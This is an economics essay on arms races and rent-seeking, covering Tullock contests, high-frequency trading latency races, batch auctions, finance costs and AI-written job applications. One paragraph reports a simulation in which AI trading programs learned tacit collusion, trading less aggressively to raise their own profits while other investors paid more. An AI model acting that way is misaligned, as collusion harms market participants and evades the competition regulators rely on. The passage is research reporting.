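A customer taken from a competitor is worth as much to a firm as one who would otherwise have bought nothing. Similarly, a coffee trader who hears of a frost a day early can profit at the expense of traders who haven't heard. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) compared what such knowledge is worth to its owner and to society.

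Suppose an island has hill farms that produce rice only in wet years and valley farms that produce it only in dry years. Either way, the island harvests 1,000 sacks worth $10 each. Wet and dry years are equally likely, so before the season a claim to a sack of hill rice sells for $5. A trader who secretly learns that the year will be wet can buy 100 claims for $500 and collect rice worth $1,000. The trader gains $500 and the sellers lose $500, but the island still harvests 1,000 sacks.

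The trader would pay up to $500 for that forecast. But if everyone hears it at once, the price of a claim jumps to $10 and nobody profits. Hirshleifer asked how much a whole community should pay an outsider for such shared knowledge, and answered "NONE", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009). The forecast can even do harm, because it removes the lucky group's reason to agree to split the harvest, which both groups could have agreed to do before they knew who would have it.

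The blog post objects that this conclusion defies common sense and experience. The objection is right about most forecasts, because people can usually act on them. If the farmers hear in time to plant more rice in the hills, the harvest grows and the forecast is worth paying for. Hirshleifer's answer applies when earlier knowledge changes who owns the rice but not how much there is. A forecast that arrives months ahead may therefore benefit everyone, while a one-second head start probably benefits only the person who has it.

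### What a transfer costs

The trader's $500 is not a loss to the island. But if five traders each spend $80 on instruments and assistants to try to get the forecast first, the island loses $400 worth of work that could have produced something else.

*The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock 2008, first published in 1967) makes this point about theft and monopoly. A stolen radio passes from its owner to the thief and still works. Society loses the time and tools that thieves put into stealing, plus what householders spend on locks. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison 2012) states the general principle that people turn a transfer into a social cost when they use up real resources to capture it.

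Tullock was writing against estimates that made monopoly look almost harmless. According to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, the economist Arnold Harberger had put the loss from monopoly in the United States of the 1950s at around 0.1 per cent of national product. Suppose a monopolist raises the price of a product from its cost of $10 to $15, and sales fall from 100 to 80. The usual method counted a loss of about $50, the benefit buyers lost from the 20 missing purchases. It ignored the extra $400 that the remaining buyers pay, because the monopolist receives it. But a firm will hire lobbyists and lawyers to win or defend that $400, and other firms will hire their own to take it away, so much of it may be spent on these efforts.

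### A contest for a fixed prize

Economists often estimate such spending with a model known as the Tullock contest. Several identical firms compete for a prize worth V, such as a large contract. Each firm buys computer processing at a cost of c per unit, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the processing that the firms buy:

*expected profit = V × (own processing ÷ total processing) − c × own processing*

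A firm keeps buying until one more unit adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs. An extra unit raises the firm's chance of winning by its rivals' processing divided by the square of the total, so it stops when:

*V × rivals' processing ÷ (total processing)² = c*

With n firms that each buy x units, the rivals of any one firm buy (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the equation gives:

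*x = (n − 1)V ÷ (n²c)*

*spending per firm = c × x = (n − 1)V ÷ n²*

The cost of processing does not appear in the second line. When two rivals compete for a $100 prize, each spends $25 whatever a unit of processing costs. If that cost halves, each buys twice as much processing for the same $25 and still has an even chance of winning. The same formula fits the five traders on the island, who each spend 4 × $500 ÷ 25 = $80.

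Each firm nevertheless has good reason to want cheaper processing, as the middle column shows.

| | Both pay $1 a unit | Only the first firm pays $0.50 | Both pay $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm's processing | 25 | 44 | 50 |
| Rival's processing | 25 | 22 | 50 |
| Spending, per firm | $25 | $22 | $25 |
| First firm's chance of winning | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| First firm's expected profit | $25 | $44 | $25 |
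| Rival's expected profit | $25 | $11 | $25 |

The first firm gains $19 from cheaper processing and loses all of it when its rival catches up. Attewell notes that Karl Marx had already described the same pattern of a brief lead followed by general imitation in the British textile industry. Unlike the processing in this example, though, the textile machines produced cloth.

Adding rivals increases the waste. Two firms together spend half of the prize, five spend 80 per cent and ten spend 90 per cent. In an ordinary market, more competitors usually mean lower prices for customers, but this contest has no customers, and somebody would receive the prize anyway.

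The result holds only if the prize stays the same however much processing the firms buy, nobody outside the contest can benefit from that processing, and the firms are alike and pay for it whether they win or lose. The exact link between processing and the chance of winning matters less. If luck plays a larger part, so that two firms' odds of winning are proportional to the square root of their processing, each spends $12.50 instead of $25, but cheaper processing still saves them nothing.

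The result is different if there is a limit to how much processing a firm can usefully do. A firm with no worthwhile use for more than 25 units still buys 25 when the cost falls to $0.50 a unit, so its bill falls to $12.50. Anyone who claims that competition will absorb all the savings from AI is therefore assuming that an extra unit always gives a firm some edge. That may be plausible for advertising to undecided customers, but it is less so for checking a tax return that is already correct.

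In the contest, demand for processing has a price elasticity of exactly one, close to the figure implied by the offices Attewell studied. Demand for useful things can have the same elasticity, so a firm cannot tell from its computing bill whether the demand is useful or part of an arms race.

### Firms that both create and take

The contest leaves out ordinary production, which also gets cheaper as technology improves. *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking* (Glode and Ordoñez, 2024) presents a model in which a technology that helps mainly with production does not draw firms away from fighting over what already exists.

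Two firms each divide their resources, such as staff, between creating something of value and taking part of what the other has created. Taking could mean suing a wealthy rival or copying its invention. A firm's profit is:

*profit = own output × share the firm keeps + rival's output × share the firm takes*

Suppose two firms each produce $100 of output and lose 20 per cent of it to the other. One more worker in production would add $5 of output, of which the firm would keep $4. One more worker taking the rival's output would capture another 4 per cent of the rival's $100, which is also $4, so the firm has no reason to move workers from one activity to the other.

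If a new technology doubles what production workers can make in both firms, an extra production worker adds $10, of which the firm keeps $8. The rival also produces twice as much, so an extra worker in taking captures 4 per cent of the rival's $200 output, which is also $8. An extra worker is still worth the same in either job, so the firm leaves its staff where they are. If the technology instead makes both firms 50 per cent better at taking, each loses 30 per cent of its output. An extra production worker is then worth $3.50 to the firm and an extra worker in taking is worth $6, so both firms move people into taking.

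When a whole industry gets better at creating, firms divide their resources as before, but when it gets better at taking, they shift resources towards taking. A technology that improves both also shifts resources towards taking, even if it improves creating far more. This holds only when the whole industry improves. If one firm alone gets better at creating, it moves staff into creating, because there is no more to take from its rival than before.

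Glode and Ordoñez illustrate the model with firms that have 25 units of resources each. If a firm puts s units into creating and x into taking, and T is the level of technology, then:

*output = T × s ÷ (1 + s)*

*share taken = T × x ÷ (1 + x)*

Both activities have diminishing returns, and a higher T improves them equally. The firms settle where a unit earns the same in either use:

*(1 − share taken) ÷ (1 + s)² = T × s ÷ [(1 + s) × (1 + x)²]*

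At T = 0.5, the solution is 12 units for taking and 13 for creating, which makes both sides of the equation about 0.00275. Solving it at higher levels of T gives the other columns.

| Level of technology (T) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units used for taking, out of 25 | 12.0 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Share of its output a firm loses | 46% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Output per firm | 0.464 | 0.680 | 0.813 | 0.808 |
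| Output without any rent-seeking | 0.481 | 0.721 | 0.913 | 0.962 |
| Shortfall | 3% | 6% | 11% | 16% |

Output peaks at about 0.817 when T is near 0.97, then falls as the technology improves. The fall, though striking, is the result least relevant to real industries, because it happens only where each firm loses more than nine-tenths of what it makes. The growing shortfall is more worrying because it appears at every level in the table.

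How many staff firms divert to taking, and how much output they lose as a result, depends on the formulas. With the formulas used here, 13 units create 97 per cent as much as 25, so a firm can divert almost half its staff and lose little output. If output rose in proportion to the units used, firms would put only 3.2 units into taking at T = 0.5, but they would produce 13 per cent less than they could. At T = 1, they would put 12 units into taking and lose nearly half their possible output.

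In the model, wages are also a poor guide to usefulness. When firms bid for resources, they pay what each unit earns them, including what it helps them take from others. At T = 0.5, that price is almost twice what the last unit would add to output in an economy without rent-seeking. Glode and Ordoñez suggest this could help explain high pay in finance, and they apply the model to high-speed trading, the subject of the next section.

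They do not estimate how much rent-seeking there is, so they cannot tell from their model how much of any productivity slowdown it caused. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) listed zero-sum rent-seeking among four explanations for weak productivity growth, but found slow adoption the most convincing.

### When better technology favours production

Progress shifts firms' resources towards taking only if, at their current division of resources, it raises the profit from an extra unit of taking by a larger percentage than the profit from an extra unit of creating. In the basic model it always does, because better taking also reduces how much of its own output a firm keeps.

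The condition can fail if the amount at stake does not grow with what rivals produce. Suppose firms compete for a fixed pool of government grants, and AI makes their factories twice as productive but their grant applications only slightly more persuasive. A factory worker now earns the firm much more than before and a grant writer only a little more, so firms move staff into production.

Whether lawsuits meet the condition depends on the limit on damages. If courts can award up to everything a defendant has, a richer defendant is a better target and the condition holds. A low fixed limit would remove the extra gain from suing someone richer. Lobbying over tax revenue meets the condition because the revenue grows with the economy. If two industries each earn $100 million and pay a fifth in tax, the revenue is $40 million, and shifting a tenth of it to one industry is worth $4 million to that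 industry. If both earn twice as much, the same shift is worth $8 million.

Glode and Ordoñez conclude that governments should make taking less profitable, for example by taxing or penalising it or by strengthening property rights, instead of only promoting better production. The advice is sensible where officials can tell taking from producing, but many jobs involve both, and a tax on patent lawsuits would also fall on inventors with a good case.

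### Competition as a source of innovation

The economist William Baumol saw arms races as one of capitalism's strengths. *The Innovation Arms Race* (Ahmad, de Bodt and Harford, 2023) opens with a 2002 passage in which he described firms whose success forces their rivals to step up their efforts, with innovation as "the prime weapon". The inventions remain even if the firms gain little on balance.

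Ahmad and colleagues looked for arms races among listed American companies outside finance from 1996 to 2019. They measured how many innovative companies each firm's ten closest rivals had bought. When this measure rose by one standard deviation, the firm's research spending the next year was higher by 5 per cent of the average, and its purchases of innovative companies were higher by 42 per cent of the average. Firms that spent more than usual under this pressure lost about 10 per cent of their market valuation. Most of the effect came from high-technology companies.

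One example is the contest between Google and Microsoft over online advertising. In 2007 Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick for $3.1 billion. Microsoft, which had also wanted DoubleClick, quickly bought another advertising company, aQuantive, for $6 billion, 85 per cent above its market price. Five years later Microsoft wrote off $6.2 billion. By Tullock's reasoning, most of that was a transfer to aQuantive's shareholders rather than a loss to society. The loss to society was the other work that engineers, managers and bankers could have done.

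Firms got no fewer patents or patent citations for their money when rivals spent more. Ahmad and colleagues infer that the value the firms lost went to consumers. The inference is plausible but indirect, because they did not measure prices or consumers' gains. Companies can also file patents mainly to threaten competitors. Shareholders of acquired companies did well, so some of the buyers' loss went to them.

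The market for AI models offers better evidence on customers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly sales from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between models from different companies. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96 per cent in a year, although the model itself had not changed. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

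This is a Red Queen race for the companies, but users have benefited because the price of a given level of quality fell by about 70 per cent a year. Buyers gained by moving to new models, and almost none of the fall came from price cuts on existing ones. The race also reduced the companies' income less than their falling market shares suggest. The market grew about twelvefold in a typical leading model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 per cent less in dollars.

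Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the companies invest too much or too little. A company that improves its model counts profit taken from rivals as a gain, which encourages it to invest too much. It ignores the benefit to users that it cannot charge for, which has the opposite effect. They estimated the ratio between the two:

*profit taken from rivals ÷ uncharged benefit to users = rivals' market share ÷ share of everyone except the company*

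With three large companies at 27 per cent each and other options at 19 per cent, the ratio is 54 ÷ 73, or 0.74. For every $100 of benefit that users get without paying for it, a large company takes $74 from its rivals. By this account, the companies in the race invest too little.

The direction of that result depends heavily on the method. If companies set prices as the model assumes, the ratio is below one whenever users have any other option, so no set of market shares could have shown overinvestment. Zhang and colleagues also tried other estimates of how buyers respond to prices, with profit margins of 40 to 80 per cent, and got ratios from 0.15 to 0.89. It is somewhat reassuring that these are all below one, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clean experiment on prices.

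The users are often firms with rivals of their own, which is a bigger difficulty for Solow's question. A company may pay for a better model to write more effective advertisements than a competitor's. The calculation counts the company's extra profit as a benefit but does not subtract the competitor's loss. Competition between AI developers can therefore benefit their customers while intensifying an arms race among those customers. About half of the marketplace's classified traffic was for programming, which can either raise output or only help a firm compete with its rivals.

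### Sales staff and zero-sum work

If competition absorbs the savings from computers, more people should be working in jobs that help firms compete. In *Innovation and the Productivity Crisis*, Baily and Chakrabarti (1988) proposed that American firms had spent their savings from computers on extra marketing, sales and service staff as competition at home and abroad grew fiercer. They built a model to simulate the loss of productivity. They also considered other causes of the productivity slowdown, including oil prices, recessions and slower innovation.

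Attewell checked the hypothesis against employment figures for 1982 to 1988 in manufacturing, services, and the finance, insurance and property sector. Sales employment had grown much less than the number of managers and accounted for little of the growth in overhead. This is good evidence against the hypothesis as Baily and Chakrabarti stated it, but weaker evidence against competition as a cause, because the sales figures leave out managers who plan advertising campaigns and outside agencies that firms can hire to compete on their behalf.

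Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, made a wider version of the argument in an essay excerpted in Center for Jobs' *The Zero-Sum Economy* (2024). He suggested that economists look at where workers go after technology replaces them. His examples of people doing largely zero-sum work include cybercriminals and the experts who repel them, tax accountants and tax officials, and people who advertise one brand at the expense of another.

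An arms race can, in principle, absorb the whole gain from a new technology. Suppose 100 workers make 100 chairs, and new tools double what each can make. Now 50 workers can make the same 100 chairs. If the other 50 become lawyers who sue one another's clients, the town has no more chairs than before. Productivity in the chair workshops has still doubled, so a study of the workshops alone would make the tools look like a great success.

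Turner's figures are less persuasive than his mechanism. He cites an estimate that management and administration account for 17.6 per cent of American jobs and 30 per cent of all pay. Finance and business services had grown in 20 years from 15 to 18 per cent of jobs and from 20 to 24 per cent of measured output. But these categories include people who schedule factory shifts or process mortgages. Some of the growth may also be work that manufacturers used to do themselves and now buy from specialists.

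Even if finance and business services had produced nothing of value, their growth would leave much of the slowdown unexplained. The share of workers in other jobs fell from 85 to 82 per cent over 20 years, which would have reduced output per worker by about 3.5 per cent, or just under 0.2 percentage points a year. Using shares of output instead gives nearly 0.3 points. The slowdown that Byrne and colleagues studied was more than 1¾ points a year. Zero-sum work in other industries could add to the total, but Turner says its share is inherently difficult to measure because many jobs combine creating value with taking it from others.

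### Four tests

A good way to find an arms race is to ask what happens when everyone in a particular contest spends more. Job titles are a poor guide, because the same salesperson may introduce a useful product one month and win a customer back from a rival the next.

One test is whether the rivals are competing for a fixed prize. If their combined sales, measured in units and adjusted for quality, rose by more than general economic growth would explain during a period when they spent more, at least some of the spending may have created something of value. The quality adjustment matters because buyers may be getting a better product, such as chairs shaped to their backs, even if the number of units sold stays constant.

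Researchers can test whether rivals' efforts cancel by including rivals' spending in the firm-level regressions described earlier. Suppose an extra dollar of a firm's own spending raises its sales by $1. If an extra dollar of spending by its rivals lowers those sales by $1, the efforts cancel; if it lowers them by 40 cents, 60 cents of the gain remains. Researchers should measure quantities rather than revenue, because falling prices can hide a real gain, as with the couriers.

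Rivals also tend to raise spending together in good years, so they can appear to be reacting to one another. One remedy is to find something that changed spending at some firms but had nothing to do with their rivals, such as the state tax credits for research that Ahmad and colleagues used.

**Would all the rivals accept a mutual limit?** If both firms in the contest for $100 halved their spending, their chances would stay even and each would be $12.50 better off. Such firms should welcome a rule that binds everyone, even though none would cut back alone. It is therefore a sign of an arms race when firms ask for such a rule, or when their profits rise after a government imposes one.

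Firms' support for a limit on spending does not prove that the spending is wasteful, since they would also welcome an agreement to stop cutting prices. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a cartel released new AI models less often than competing companies did, although more frequent releases would have benefited the public. Nor does a firm's refusal prove that the spending is useful. If two firms compete for $100 and one's processing costs a quarter of its rival's, that firm wins 80 per cent of the time and expects a profit of $64. It would refuse a rule that stopped both from spending, because an even chance of winning would be worth only $50 to it, even though the two firms waste $32 between them.

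Any limit must also cover every significant competitor. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if all the companies with proprietary AI models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41 per cent of its share in a year to models that anyone can download. A proprietary developer could reasonably reject a limit that left those models out.

**Do outsiders gain?** This is the most important test, because rivals' efforts can cancel out and still benefit everyone else. Evidence of a gain would be lower prices, better quality, shorter waits or more choice. Outsiders include the rivals of the firm's customers, who may be worse off when those customers get a better tool, and people who now pay more for staff or equipment that the contest has made scarce.

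Cheaper technology can turn a wasteful contest into a worthwhile one if the processing also benefits outsiders. Suppose each unit of processing in the two-firm contest brings outsiders 60 cents of benefit, perhaps because the firms' advertisements contain useful information. At $1 a unit, the firms buy 50 units between them for $50 and outsiders gain $30, so the contest wastes $20. At 50 cents a unit, they buy 100 units for the same $50 and outsiders gain $60, so the benefit exceeds the cost by $10. If the processing brings outsiders nothing, the waste stays at $50 however cheap processing becomes.

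## A measured case: speed in financial trading

High-frequency traders use computers to send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, and some of them pay heavily to reach an exchange before their rivals. Exchanges log the time of every order, so researchers can see who won, who lost and what winning was worth. Nobody has added up all the spending, but one cable alone cost an estimated $300 million. Spread Networks finished it in 2010, along a nearly straight route between Chicago and New York, and it cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. Traders were soon using microwave links about 30 per cent faster than cable.

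### How a trader profits from being first

On a stock exchange, firms called market makers post a price at which they will buy a share and a slightly higher price at which they will sell it. The difference, called the spread, is the market maker's income and a cost to investors.

Suppose a fund holding the shares in the S&P 500 index trades in New York, while futures contracts on the same index trade in Chicago. A market maker in New York offers to sell 1,000 shares of the fund at $100.01. Then the price in Chicago jumps, so a share of the fund is now worth $100.05.

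1. Six fast firms, including the market maker, see the new Chicago price at practically the same moment.
2. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer.
3. The other five firms send orders to buy at $100.01.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message comes first, that firm gets shares worth $100.05 for $100.01 each. It gains $40 and the market maker loses $40.

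Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping. Unlike the trader with the secret rice forecast, the winner knows nothing that the other five don't. The race corrects the New York price a few millionths of a second sooner, which is unlikely to help anyone make a better investment.

If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker loses the race five times out of six, at an average cost of $33.33 per jump, which it has to recover through a wider spread. It could instead have earned an average of $6.67 per jump by racing to snipe another firm's offer, so it will post prices only if the spread makes up for that too. Investors therefore pay the whole $40. If they trade 10,000 shares between one jump and the next, the race costs them 0.4 cents a share.

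### Faster races for the same prize

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied this pair of markets using data from the exchanges' feeds for 2005 to 2011. Prices in Chicago and New York moved together almost perfectly over a minute or an hour, but hardly at all over a millisecond. This repeatedly opened price gaps that a fast trader could exploit.

The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, so traders had become about 14 times faster at closing gaps. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout. The number of gaps rose and fell with market volatility, and competition did not reduce it.

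When the two couriers in the earlier example competed on price, their extra profit went to their customers. Competition between these traders only raised the speed they needed to win, as the contest formula predicts for a fixed prize. The prize is fixed in that it does not depend on the traders' speed, though it is larger in years with more price jumps.

Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. They could not extend the figure to other markets, because they chose a trade whose gaps were easy to see. Their data also showed when a gap existed but not which firms tried to exploit it.

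### Counting the losers

An exchange's public records leave out orders that arrive too late, because a failed order does not change the list of available prices. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses the messages between traders and the exchange, including the replies sent when orders failed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority obtained the data from the London Stock Exchange under its legal powers. The data cover 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, the 350 largest listed British companies and about 2.2 billion messages.

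Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same offer, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The longest gap they allowed was the exchange's processing time plus 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), the fastest reaction they had observed. The total was usually about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

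Coincidence can explain few of these races. The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies listed in London, had 537 races a day. If messages had arrived at random, two of the relevant kind would have come within 200 microseconds of each other only about 1.4 times a day.

| FTSE 100 companies, London, autumn 2015 | |
|---|---|
| Races per company per day | 537, or about one a minute |
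| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Total time spent in races, per company | 0.043 seconds a day |
| Share of trading volume in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

The margins were so small that in about 4 per cent of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers gave the win to the trader whose message had arrived later.

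The six leading firms did about 80 per cent of the trading against posted offers in races, but they had posted only 42 per cent of those offers. Most of the rest of the market was therefore on the losing side. Two of the six also did a good deal of market making, while the other four won 54 per cent of the races and posted 11 per cent of the offers. Glode and Ordoñez model this mixture of creating and taking, and the two are unusually easy to separate in the London data.

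Each race costs an investor very little. On a £10,000 trade outside a race, the investor paid a little over £3 through the spread. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that latency arbitrage accounted for about 53p of this, so trading would be 17 per cent cheaper without it. They derived the 17 per cent from a model of how market makers set their spreads, not from a market that had ended the races.

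The estimated saving also depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It falls to 7 per cent with a limit of 50 microseconds and rises to 42 per cent with a limit of 3 milliseconds, which includes slower firms that may still have been racing.

Aquilina and colleagues put the total prize in British shares at about £60 million a year. Applying the same rate to stock markets worldwide gave $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, and $7 billion for the volatile year of 2020. The worldwide estimates depend on other countries' markets working like London's in 2015. They leave out currencies, government bonds and futures, where there may be many more such races.

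Under the contest formula, six equal firms competing for a prize of $4.8 billion would spend five-sixths of it, or $4 billion. Some of that spending would be a further transfer rather than waste, for instance where an exchange charges more for a fast connection than it costs to provide. Even if the whole $4.8 billion were wasted, it would be less than a hundredth of one per cent of world output. High-frequency trading is good evidence that an arms race can absorb better technology, but this race is far too small to explain a national productivity slowdown.

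### What automation gave investors

Until the 1990s, people on trading floors handled most trades. Computers do the same work with far fewer staff, and they can update thousands of prices at once. Speed helps traders snipe old prices, but it also helps market makers change their prices before someone does. Market makers that can do this run less risk of selling at an old price, so they can offer narrower spreads.

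Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move to electronic markets clearly reduced the cost of trading. Their evidence includes a 2011 study by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld of what happened after the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically in 2003, starting with some companies and adding others over several months. Spreads on large companies' shares narrowed as computers did more of the trading. Because the change came at different times for different companies, a general improvement in the market is unlikely to explain the result.

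Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before traders went from competing over milliseconds to competing over microseconds. The later race cannot have caused those earlier savings, but it might have brought smaller savings of its own, so the dates alone do not show whether it lowered costs.

The London data allow a more direct comparison, because the same market makers traded both in races and outside them. Outside races, they earned about 0.24 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) on the value of each trade, after allowing for how the price moved over the next ten seconds. In races, they lost 1.83 basis points. Even the six fastest firms lost 1.70 basis points when someone else reached their offers first. Automated market making was modestly profitable outside races, and the races made it more expensive.

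Bad weather provided another test because heavy rain and snow disrupt microwave signals. In 2011 and 2012, only a small group of firms had microwave links between Chicago and New York. When the weather was bad, these firms had to use the same cable as everyone else, so they lost their speed advantage while the market stayed fully automated. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) found that trading costs fell at these times, as did adverse selection, which is what market makers lose to traders who are better informed or faster.

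Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders called the Modern Markets Initiative, drew a different lesson from the same study. Trading costs had risen when a few firms got microwave links, but they fell again once the links were widely available, and Harts said that "market quality was restored, rain or shine". He had a point, since the harm to investors seems greatest when a few firms are much faster than the rest. But firms still have a reason to spend after access widens, because once every serious competitor has a microwave link, each needs something faster to get ahead. The London firms were still competing on speed several years later.

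### Auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues blamed the race on the rule that exchanges process orders one at a time. They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes all possible trades at a single price.

In the earlier example, the market maker would be safe if its cancellation arrived before the auction, even if the five buyers' orders arrived first. If the cancellation came too late, the buyers would have to outbid one another for the 1,000 shares, which would push the price up to about $100.05, and the market maker would lose almost nothing. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time.

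Waiting can harm investors who need to trade at once or want to see prices continuously. Jagannathan (2019), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took a sequence of orders from a continuous market and matched them in auctions one second apart. The trades and prices were nearly the same as in the continuous market. This suggests that a short wait does little harm, although traders would probably send different orders if the rules changed.

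Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every five seconds from 2014 until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. It had been the only major market to hold such auctions throughout the day, according to the Taipei Times (2020). If the arms-race account is right, market makers should have lost more to faster traders after the switch.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that adverse selection rose substantially after the switch to continuous trading, and that falls in other trading costs offset only part of the increase. Trading volume also grew, and the researchers thought latency arbitrage was probably the reason. An earlier draft was more critical of the switch, reporting higher trading costs and worse liquidity, which is the ease of trading without moving the price.

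Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and credited continuous trading with narrower spreads, more liquidity and higher volume. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with a commercial interest in the rules, but the timing of the switch is a greater problem for its comparison. Taiwan moved to continuous trading in the first weeks of the pandemic, after a sell-off had cut the value of Taiwanese shares by $340 billion in a fortnight. The comparison with Hong Kong is reliable only if the crisis affected both markets in the same way.

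Higher volume is also poor evidence of a benefit, since races made up more than a fifth of volume in London. The rise in adverse selection is stronger evidence, because the arms-race account predicts it more specifically. But Taiwan's auctions were five seconds apart, 50 times the interval Budish and colleagues proposed, and investors may well have gained from no longer having to wait that long. The switch is therefore a fair test of whether auctions protect market makers, but it is only weak evidence about whether an auction every tenth of a second would be better for everyone.

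Some exchanges have tried a simpler remedy, a delay called a speed bump. The most direct kind delays orders that would trade against a posted price but lets market makers cancel immediately. In the example, delaying the five buyers by even one millisecond would give the market maker ample time to withdraw its offer.

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of this kind in 2015, and researchers disagree about its effect. Haoming Chen and three colleagues found that it helped market makers on Alpha but worsened trading conditions in the Canadian market as a whole. Lisa Anderson and colleagues, in a Bank of Canada working paper, found no evidence that it changed trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the effect of the delay hard to isolate.

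Neither study tests what would happen if the race ended everywhere, because the same shares traded on other Canadian exchanges without the delay, and firms still had reason to pay for speed. A market maker could also watch trades on those exchanges and use the delay to withdraw its offers on Alpha, leaving investors unable to trade at prices they had just seen. As with the mutual limits in the previous section, a rule that covers one exchange may only move the contest to another.

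### The cost of finance as a whole

High-frequency trading is a small part of finance. Philippon (2015), in *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, asked whether the whole American industry had become cheaper for its customers over about 130 years, a period that runs from paper ledgers to electronic trading. He divided the industry's yearly income, which includes both wages and profits, by the value of the financial assets it creates and looks after, such as loans, bonds, shares and deposits:

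*unit cost of finance = finance industry's income ÷ value of the assets it handles*

If the industry earns $200 billion a year from handling $10 trillion of assets, the unit cost is 2 per cent. Roughly speaking, a borrower then pays 7 per cent for money on which a saver earns 5.

Philippon found that the cost was around 2 per cent a year and had risen over the previous 30 years. *The Shocking Inefficiency of Wall Street*, a New Republic article about his research, put the historical range at 1.3 to 2.3 per cent and reported that the finance industry supplied loans, bonds and shares more cheaply in 1900 than in 2010. Philippon updated the series in 2016 and found that the cost had fallen only slightly since the financial crisis.

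In a 2011 draft, Philippon suggested that more trading, of doubtful value to society, had cancelled out the gains from better information technology. If so, finance would be a very large example of the Red Queen effect. But the unit cost does not show how the industry spent its income, and other explanations fit the same figures.

One explanation is that the finance industry now serves more difficult customers. A bank can assess a loan to a large, established company cheaply, but a new business or a household with little savings needs more checking for each dollar lent. Suppose safe loans cost 1 per cent a year to handle and risky ones 4 per cent. If the share of risky loans rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the average cost rises from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent, even though no bank has become less efficient. After adjusting for such changes, Philippon found that the cost was fairly stable over the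 long run instead of rising. This is still surprising, because information, the industry's main raw material, had become much cheaper to process.

Like the official measures of bank output, the unit cost can miss gains in convenience, such as paying a bill by phone at midnight. It can also miss the reduction in risk when savers spread their money over more investments than they once could, as they may now do. Rising share prices, however, make the unit cost look lower, because the industry appears to be handling more assets although it has done no extra work.

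High income could also reflect rents rather than waste, for instance if fund managers charge more than they would in a competitive market. In any case, the speed race accounts for little of the sector's income. American finance and insurance earn well over $1 trillion a year, and the money to be won from latency arbitrage in shares worldwide is less than half of one per cent of that.

### Traders that learn

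Most of the trading in these studies involved programs that reacted to simple signals, such as a price change on another exchange. Newer programs can learn their own strategies, which may not always involve racing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several AI traders had information about what an asset was worth. The programs learned by trial and error and could not communicate, yet they came to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised profits for each of them.

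In some of the simulations, the programs learned to hold back because aggressive trading provoked the others to do the same. In others, they stopped trying aggressive strategies after early bad luck with them. In both cases, prices reflected the traders' information less well. The programs were much simpler than current AI systems, and real markets have many more participants, so the simulations do not show how common such behaviour is. They do suggest that a regulator could see AI traders racing less while other investors paid more.

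## Applying the tests to AI in hiring, medical billing and the courts

An exchange's computers record who won a race to trade and by how many microseconds. Nobody keeps such exact records of job applications, medical bills or lawsuits. In all three settings, people now use AI to write documents that the other side has to read and answer. This could lead to an arms race, but the documents can also be useful, for instance if they help an employer choose the right person.

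### Job applications

Applicants compete for jobs, and the number of jobs hardly depends on how many people apply for each. Applicants spend time and money applying, and employers spend time reading the applications. Axios (2026) reports a recruiting firm's estimate that recruiters handle about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. If each application takes two minutes to read, that is almost ten hours of reading per hire, up from just over three.

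AI cannot explain the whole rise, because the comparison starts almost two years before ChatGPT was released. But AI has made mass applications very cheap. According to the website The State of AI, the chief executive of Greenhouse, a hiring platform with around 175,000 open jobs, said candidates can buy tools for about $20 that apply to all of those jobs.

Bagga and Mann (2026), in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*, trace the problem back to the online applications of the 1990s. Since then, American firms have employed a growing share of their staff to screen candidates, yet hires relative to job seekers and vacancies have roughly halved. In their model, when it is easier to apply, firms can be choosier and keep jobs open longer. They estimate that AI speeds up this trend by making it even easier to apply, but that it also makes applications less informative, which offsets about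 half of the effect. Slower hiring is not necessarily wasteful, because a choosier firm may find a better worker.

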